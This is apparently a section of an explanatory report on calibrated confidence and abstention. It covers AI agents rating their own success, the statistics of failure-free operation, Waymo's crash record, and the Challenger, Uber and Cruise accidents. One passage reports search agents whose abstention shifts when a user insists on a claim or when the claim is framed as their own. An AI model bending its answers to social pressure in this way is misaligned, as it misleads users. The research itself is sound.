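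It may be easier to train a separate component to decide which answers to release than to train the model itself. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which answers earn rewards, in four variants with three runs each. Separately, they left the model unchanged and trained a selector on 8,000 of its answers to predict which ones were right. The baseline was a threshold on calibrated P(True).

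None of the reinforcement-learning variants produced consistent gains. On questions from the same trivia collection as the training data, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector did better than the baseline on both measures:

| | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

On a second collection, the selector again beat the baseline but scored lower than a policy of always abstaining. Terven and colleagues used little computing power for reinforcement learning and only 504 training questions, so a larger effort might succeed. Moon cites 2025 work in which models each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. Such a model has to be retrained or replaced whenever the penalty for a mistake changes.

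### Agents that judge their own work

An AI agent carries out tasks over many steps, such as browsing the web, running programs or changing a database. A mistake in one step can mislead it in later ones, so its confidence has to cover the whole task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this whole-task confidence for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

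The study tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must leave the booking database in the right state. Each agent attempted every task five times. After finishing, it reviewed its record of the task and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded.

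Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination separately, and found that calibration was clearly better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the newest, was even underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination had not noticeably improved on GAIA and had got worse in some of the newest models. These agents had become better at estimating how often they succeed but not at picking out the tasks they had failed, which moved them closer to the forecaster who reports the base rate for every patient.

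The τ-bench results are harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination has generally improved in newer models, possibly because the customer's replies give the agent clues about how it is doing. But their detailed plots show severe overconfidence, and for most models, discarding low-confidence attempts raised accuracy no more than discarding attempts at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The main analysis has only 26 tasks, so a few failures can change the result considerably.

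There were so few tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50. Leaving out those tasks improved the agents' calibration more than any other aspect of their reliability. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key is marked wrong and looks overconfident, so some of the overconfidence in published results may come from benchmark errors.

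Many agents also succeeded in some attempts at a task and failed in others, although the task was identical and the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could. If an agent succeeds three times out of five, the best it can do before starting is report a 60% chance of success. A more precise estimate has to come from watching the attempt itself.

The researchers asked the agent for its confidence only after it had finished, so these experiments don't test whether an agent can foresee a failure. Confidence reported at that point is useful when a person reviews the work before it takes effect, but it comes too late if the agent has already refunded the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues chose the method because anyone can use it through an ordinary interface, without access to token probabilities or activations. They suggest looking for external warning signs during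 a task, such as a change in how often the agent uses its tools. A second agent could watch the first, but it would have the same weaknesses.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested agents that search for evidence before deciding whether to answer. It gave each agent an earlier claim about the answer and varied how the claim was presented. When the evidence was neutral and the claim appeared as the agent's own confident earlier statement, abstention by Google's Gemma fell by 32 percentage points compared with no claim. When a user insisted on the claim, abstention rose by 41 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 21 for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed for Gemma. Some of that rise may come from the request itself, because the user asked the agent to confirm the claim, and the researchers recorded an abstention if the agent replied that it couldn't.

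## What failure-free operation shows about a deployed system

The agents in those last experiments attempted fewer than 200 different tasks. A system in daily use soon has a much longer record, and its owners often cite how long it has run without a serious failure. Bayesians, frequentists and engineers disagree about how safe a system is after n miles or hours without such a failure.

### Three divided by n

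Suppose that failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of no failures in n miles is then e^(−λn). A frequentist looks for the rates that would make such a clean record surprising, because it would happen less than 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda n}<0.05\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\lambda>\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. After a million clean miles, the bound is three failures per million miles. (The delivery robot that needed 302 clear crossings used essentially this calculation.)

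A Bayesian with a flat prior over λ gets the same number, because her posterior density is n·e^(−λn), which puts 95% of the probability below 3/n. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior proportional to 1/√λ, which favours low rates and gives the same conclusions whether one works with failures per mile or miles per failure. With his prior, the 95% bound is 1.9/n.

| Method | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of another n miles without a failure |
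|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | 3.0/n | At least 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Flat prior | 3.0/n | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.9/n | 71% |

However long a system has run without failure, someone who started with a flat prior thinks it is as likely as not to fail before it has run that long again.

### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. If nobody dies, the answer is

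$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Even this is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would have a 74% chance. Once deaths occur, testers have to estimate the death rate, and estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

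### The worst prior that fits what the assessors believe

Assessors usually know more about a system than its mileage, such as how its makers designed and tested it. A Bayesian can put this knowledge into the prior, but few assessors could defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures the conclusions depend heavily on the prior, so including details nobody believes in can make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

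In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they are willing to assert, and all the priors that fit those beliefs form a credal set. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then searches this set and uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose assessors want to claim that a car's fatality rate is at most p. The only thing they will assert in advance is that the rate is at most ε, some figure lower than p, with probability θ. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above p. Rates just above p make the claim false, but they are also the unacceptable rates most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles without a death, the assessors' confidence in the claim is therefore at least

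$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Take p to be RAND's human rate and ε to be a tenth of it. The miles needed for 95% confidence are:

| Prior confidence that the car is ten times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Assessors need fewer miles than RAND's 275 million only if their prior confidence is above about 56%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. Much of the final 95% confidence then comes from the prior confidence, which somebody has to justify.

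If someone does die, the assessors need a further assumption, such as a death rate below which no real car could go. Without it, the worst prior could put all of the probability θ at a rate of practically zero. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so observing one would reduce their confidence to almost nothing.

The method can also guide how fast to expand a fleet. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their software has no fault that could cause a certain kind of accident. Before any driving, the chance of no such accident over any distance is at least 90%. After n miles without one, the chance of driving another n without one is at least 97%, whatever the accident rate would be if the engineers were wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which uses such bounds to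 plan deployment in stages. A small fleet limits the harm while confidence is low, and its safe operation helps to justify a larger one.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by the 3/n rule takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy running nonstop, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

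Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that better statistics would not close this gap. Suppose, for example, that assessors are 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and 1,000 copies then run for over a year without failing, for a total of ten million hours. Conservative inference assumes the worst case, in which a faulty program would fail just over once in a billion hours. The odds that the program is fault-free then rise by only 1%, which raises the assessors' confidence from 90% to 90.1%. Littlewood and Strigini also thought that evidence from earlier products and from good development practice could add only a little.

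Running two separately written programs reduces the testing needed only if their failures are independent. Engineers can verify by testing that each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and independent failures would coincide only once in ten billion hours. But shared causes matter here, as they did for reactor safety systems. If one failure in 1,000 affects both programs, joint failures happen once in 100 million hours, ten times the permitted rate. Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that engineers can't simply assume independence. To show by testing that joint failures are rare enough, they would have to run the pair for three billion hours, the same time a single program would need.

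In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity makes systems more reliable, but they say the size of the gain is very hard to establish.

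Engineers reply that testing is only part of their evidence. They also understand how the system works, have analysed its hazards and can add a simple, verifiable guard. An assurance case sets out how this evidence supports a claim of safety. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, reviewers record every doubt about the argument, and the developers must refute each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk. Reviewers also ask how strongly each piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. A test that finds no errors is weak evidence if it would probably have missed any that existed.

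A finished assurance case should give a failure rate and a degree of confidence in that rate. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system fails once in a billion hours, and that it fails once in a million hours if they are wrong. The average rate is then about 51 failures per billion hours, nearly all of it from the possibility that they are wrong. Three million hours without a failure would reduce this average to about 3.6, because a system that failed once in a million hours would probably have failed by then. Operation can therefore expose large mistakes in an assurance case. But it can't distinguish one failure in a billion hours from one in 100 million, so engineers have to rely on their design evidence for that.

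Learned systems have less of that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers have little detailed understanding of how these systems work, so they must rely on methods like random testing, which give very low confidence. The operating record therefore matters more.

### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the longest published record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that drivers never report to the police.

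The counts below follow from Waymo's published differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

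These differences are far too large to be luck. The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, since it had none in any of them, but the 3/n bound shows how different the evidence is:

| Area | Waymo miles | Human serious crashes per million miles | 95% upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
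| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Average human drivers in Atlanta would have had about two serious crashes over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none. The bound therefore does not rule out a crash rate higher than theirs.

Even the combined data are inconclusive for some kinds of crash. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but the difference is not statistically significant. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

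In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently studied a smaller part of the record, about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read descriptions of the crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Only three crashes involved cyclists, so the interval for those ran from 62% lower to 269% higher.

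Waymo had no fatal crashes in this period, but that is very weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers. The human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a rate higher than RAND's partly because it counts each driver involved. At the study's rate, there is a one in three chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six. If Waymo had one over that distance, the difference would be statistically significant, but with two it would not be. Waymo's total is no longer zero, because in January 2025 a speeding driver caused a fatal crash in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo.

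### Whether the comparison is fair

The human crash rate depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland. The studies also count Waymo's crashes differently, so Waymo's rate is 0.67 in its own study and 0.31 in the IIHS study. These rates give reductions of 90% and 76%. Two such different methods both finding a large reduction is reassuring, but their estimates of its size differ by much more than the narrow intervals for chance suggest.

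Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no passengers to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved an empty car. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries.

Critics also say that the average human driver sets too low a standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people, some of them in old cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low", and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. According to Waymo, such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That would reduce the total by only about an eighth.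 Waymo also cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021.

Comparing Waymo's cars with average drivers is the right way to estimate how crashes change when the cars replace typical driving. It doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable, as both Waymo and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgment that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents that a human driver starts. If regulators set RAND's target 100 times lower, the cars would need 27.5 billion miles without a death. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need well over a century to drive that far.

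The record is also incomplete. According to Infobae, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that combined figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams. Most of Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal crash records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions by hand, which they say will become impractical as fleets grow.

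### Software updates and new cities

The 3/n rule assumes that one unchanging system drives all n miles. Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If it released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would average three or four serious crashes and well under one fatal crash over that distance, so each version would be replaced long before anyone could measure its fatality rate.

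A cumulative average can also hide a recent change. If Waymo's rate of injury crashes had doubled in the latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have dropped only from 82% to 79%.

Most updates presumably make the cars safer, or at least no worse. But suppose the old version has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and an update has a 1% chance of raising this to 1. The expected rate then roughly doubles, and the old version's miles provide no direct evidence about that 1% chance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* reviews methods that carry evidence across an update if assessors can say how confident they are that it is an improvement. Waymo relies on tests of each release and on its own safety case. Earlier studies, which Teoh and colleagues compare with their own, provide some support for this. Crash rates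 were 64% lower than those of human drivers in a 2017 study of Google's test cars and 55% lower in a 2024 study of Waymo.

New cities raise the same difficulty. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Waymo's comparison covers only five areas, none of which gets appreciable snow. For driving in snow, n is therefore practically zero, and 3/n sets no useful limit on the failure rate.

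Waymo argues that good results increase confidence in the process it uses to approve each expansion. That is reasonable, but the process is tested once per area, not once per mile, and this comparison covers five areas. If five areas chosen at random had all turned out well, the 95% upper bound on the share of new areas that would turn out badly would still be 45%. Waymo didn't choose its areas at random, so even that bound may not apply to a city with harsh winters.

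### Why weather forecasters can check themselves

Weather forecasters also make predictions under changing conditions, but they usually learn within a day whether they were right. The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain across the country since 1965. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined four years of these forecasts from Chicago and found that the stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained.

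Collecting enough data for such a check doesn't take long if the forecasts cover many cities. Checking whether it rains after about 30% of "30%" forecasts, to within five percentage points, takes about 320 of them. A forecaster who says "30%" on one day in ten would need about nine years to make that many in one city. With 42 cities it would take 11 weeks, or somewhat longer because nearby cities tend to have similar weather.

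*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), by Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim, covers 14 months of forecasts for 42 American locations. The company's short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But when the company forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only about 5% of the time. Nate Silver explains in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the company exaggerated small chances on purpose, because people complain more about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine. Anyone who kept a record of the forecasts and the weather could discover this bias and correct for it.

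A driverless car makes some predictions that its developers can easily check, such as where a cyclist will be in two seconds. They can collect millions of these predictions and measure calibration directly. But good calibration on ordinary cyclists doesn't establish calibration for the rare one who falls into the road, just as a good record on rain doesn't show that a forecaster can predict tornadoes.

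Crash rates don't measure a car's uncertainty, so a low rate can't show whether the car detected when it was guessing or drove cautiously enough to avoid crashing when it guessed wrong. Waymo's cars can contact a person for help in unusual situations. Evaluators could compare those requests with what the car would have done without help, and check a sample of cases where it made no request. That would be closer to how weather forecasters compare their probabilities with what happened.

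## Accidents in which a guess was treated as knowledge

Accident investigators reconstruct what information the people or software involved had at each moment, so investigations can sometimes show what crash rates can't. Investigators have done this in detail for the loss of a space shuttle and two crashes of driverless cars. In each case, information that could have served as a warning was available before the harm occurred.

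### Challenger and the estimates of failure

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but rubber stiffens in the cold. The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) that morning, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C).

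President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers that included the physicist Richard Feynman. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Estimates of the risk of main engine failure were just as far apart. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000.

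The best available data were closer to the engineers' figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring this below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA had analysed some subsystems numerically, but its safety assessments of the shuttle as a whole were all qualitative.

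All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but this was very weak evidence for the managers' figure. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and practically 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the record favoured the lower figure by a factor of only 1.27. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on that risk of about 1 in 8.

Those flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded some O-rings and blown past others, although the design allowed for neither. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. In tests, a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman disagreed. He compared the O-ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

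Officials also relied on a formula for predicting erosion, which engineers had fitted to earlier measurements. Some of those measurements were twice what the formula predicted. Scatter of that size would use up much of a threefold margin by itself, and the strength of the gas jet was unpredictable too.

Feynman found that the rules for the main engines had gradually loosened in the same way. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades, NASA set a limit of 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Officials defended this limit as cautious because it was less than half the 3,800 seconds that one turbine had run without a crack. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

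### The night before the launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, asked for a telephone conference with NASA when they heard the weather forecast. According to the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold O-rings would seal too slowly, and compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't, because he had no data for such temperatures. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in its experience.

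George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection.

Lund later testified that his team had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, instead of having to show that it was ready, as they normally did. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the six joints of this type held during the launch, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. Under the abstention rule, requiring proof of failure means launching unless the probability of disaster is close to 1, a threshold that no reasonable set of losses would give.

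Somebody at the conference also objected that a flight at 75°F had suffered a gas leak, so temperature didn't seem to matter. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that managers had looked for a trend only among the flights with damage. Those seven flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. The undamaged flights change the picture:

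| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage to these joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The boosters from one of the warmer flights sank, so nobody could inspect them. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about 1 time in 250.

The commission concluded that damage was "almost a certainty" below 65°F. That is also too confident, since four damaged flights out of four are compatible at the 95% level with a true rate as low as 47%. The count also leaves out the nozzle joints. The commission's own list shows damage to one kind of joint or the other on ten of the 19 warmer flights that could be inspected. With both kinds included, the pattern would arise by chance about 11% of the time. However, there was a good reason to treat the two kinds separately, because Thiokol had already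 said in 1985 that the joints between the booster segments posed the greater risk.

### What the O-ring data can say about 31°F

In 1989, the statistician Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues analysed the 23 flights with recovered boosters. Each flight had six O-rings of the relevant type, and 9 of the 138 showed damage. A logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to probabilities, gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=5.085-0.1156\,t$$

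where p is the probability of damage to one O-ring and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The usual approximation gives these 95% intervals:

| Joint temperature | Best estimate of p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 5% | 2% to 10% |
| 53°F | 26% | 9% to 56% |
| 31°F | 82% | 16% to 99% |

In coursework, Jackson repeats the analysis with a slightly different method and gets an interval of 12.6% to 97.4% at 36°F. The interval is so wide that the 82% figure is a guess. But damage would be likely even near the lower end of the interval. If each of six O-rings had an independent 16% chance of damage, the chance of damage to at least one would be 65%.

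Shuttles had survived all the earlier damage, so Dalal and colleagues also estimated the chance that a joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. With these figures, waiting was the better choice if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as a delay. It clearly was, so the decision didn't require a precise estimate.

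The intervals in the table assume that the curve keeps its shape below 53°F, where there were no flights. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, warns that choosing one model and then treating it as correct often makes intervals too narrow. He describes a group of experts who in 1980 used ten economic models to forecast oil prices. Under the group's main scenario, the models' forecasts for 1986 implied a price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% interval of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. One of the group's 11 other scenarios came fairly close, but the interval was based only on the main scenario.

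A Bayesian analysis can include what engineers know about rubber. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the step from 53°F to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation" and consider logistic regression inherently unsuited to it. Their model uses expert judgment to extend the data and gives several posterior probabilities, one for each assumed strength of the temperature effect. This would have given Boisjoly's knowledge a formal role, but he would have had to express it in numbers on the evening he told NASA he had none.

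The engineers' limit of 53°F worked like the operating limits that designers set for a machine, and it required no probability estimate or new statistics. It gave NASA a correct and usable warning hours before the launch, but NASA had no rule that made leaving the tested range a reason to stop, whether or not anyone could show what would happen there.

### Tempe and the changing labels

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the final report that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted in November 2019. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the software was driving.

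Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The rest of the timeline comes from Smart Cities Dive and a newsletter article, *Blind Spot*:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changed its label several times and discarded its tracking history at each change |
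| 1.5 | Planned to steer around it, treating it as stationary |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency, having now labelled it a moving bicycle on a collision course |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator that the car was slowing down |

Software needs at least two positions to calculate how fast something is moving. Each time Uber's system changed its label for Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, although the change of label had no bearing on where she had been a second earlier. The system therefore lost the evidence that she was crossing the road.

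The system's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which is a case of misspecification. A confidence score for each label might not have revealed the problem, since software can assign high confidence to "vehicle" at one moment and to "bicycle" the next. But the changes of label were a sign that the system was guessing. A program could have counted these changes, or kept every recent label in a prediction set and planned for the most dangerous path that any of them allowed.

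A rule to brake while there was still room to stop would have worked even without a correct label. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. If its brakes act within 0.2 seconds and slow it by 4 m/s², it needs about 44 metres to stop. The car could therefore have tracked the object for another three seconds and still stopped without braking hard. If it had braked at 7 m/s² when it detected the emergency, with the same 0.2-second delay, it would have hit her at about 19 miles per hour instead of nearly 40.

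The car didn't brake hard because Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking and steering, which were known to behave erratically. This reduced false alarms but left the operator as the only fallback, and Uber assumed that a person with almost nothing to do would keep watching the road. The operator was looking at her phone, and the alert came a fifth of a second before impact, far short of the 10 seconds that UN rules normally require on motorways. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

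Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That suggests the sensors had supplied enough information to identify her in time. It is weaker evidence that the new software would handle the next unusual case, because Uber's developers already knew about this one.

### San Francisco and the wrong fallback

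On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a side impact because it clears the lane, but a car that has run into a person should stay where it is. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the taxi could have made an emergency stop in place but moved on because of the misclassification.

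Most of the woman's body was out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The sensors were working properly. The taxi also misjudged its position. It was already in the lane next to the curb, so it had little to gain by moving.

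Suppose that clearing the lane has a value of 1 and dragging a trapped person has a value of −1,000. The taxi should then move only if the probability that someone is trapped is below 1 in 1,001. It had been tracking a pedestrian, detected an impact and could no longer locate her. Those events didn't justify such a low probability, even if a side impact seemed the most likely explanation. A simple check could have caught this. If the software was tracking a person just before a collision and can't locate them afterwards, the car must not move until someone has looked.

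A worst-case rule also favors stopping in place, and it doesn't need the probability. If the car keeps both "side impact" and "frontal impact" in its prediction set, stopping risks blocking traffic, while moving risks dragging someone. IoT World Today quotes the investigators' conclusion that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

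Cruise's taxi had two possible fallbacks, and choosing between them depended on the same software that had just lost track of the pedestrian. Cruise also had staff who could assist its cars remotely, but Fortune (2024) reports that investigators couldn't establish exactly what these staff saw that evening.

### Limits of accident evidence

Accident investigators already know the outcome, and this affects what they look for. Draper describes a simulation in which a researcher tried 114 ways of building a regression on data with no real relationship between the variables. A fair test of such data gives an average p-value of 0.5, but the most opportunistic method gave averages well below 0.001. Anyone who searches an accident record for patterns can likewise find one that isn't real. The O-ring analysis is less vulnerable to this than most because Thiokol's engineers had named temperature as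 the danger before the launch, whereas the warnings proposed here for the two car crashes were not named in advance.

Accidents also have several causes at once. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to test the shuttle's joints for leaks, and engineers suspected that this blew holes in a protective layer of putty. All four cold flights came after the change, but the pressure alone doesn't explain the damage. Among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage to the joints between segments, compared with only two of the 11 warmer ones. In Tempe, a more attentive operator, a second operator or working emergency brakes might each have saved Herzberg, even with the same faulty tracking. One crash can't show how much each would reduce the risk in general.

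Some of the evidence comes from interested parties. Cruise commissioned the reports on its own crash, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the law firm that reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not discuss those at General Motors.

The largest gap in accident reports is that they don't count the times when the same warning appeared and nothing happened. Suppose a car's label for an object changes repeatedly on some trips, and one in 10,000 of those trips would end in a fatal crash. An investigator who studied only the crashes would find the warning every time. But a car that braked on every such warning would brake needlessly 9,999 times for each crash it prevented. Braking would still be worthwhile if a death is more than about 10,000 times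 as bad as a needless stop, but this calculation requires the missing count of uneventful trips.

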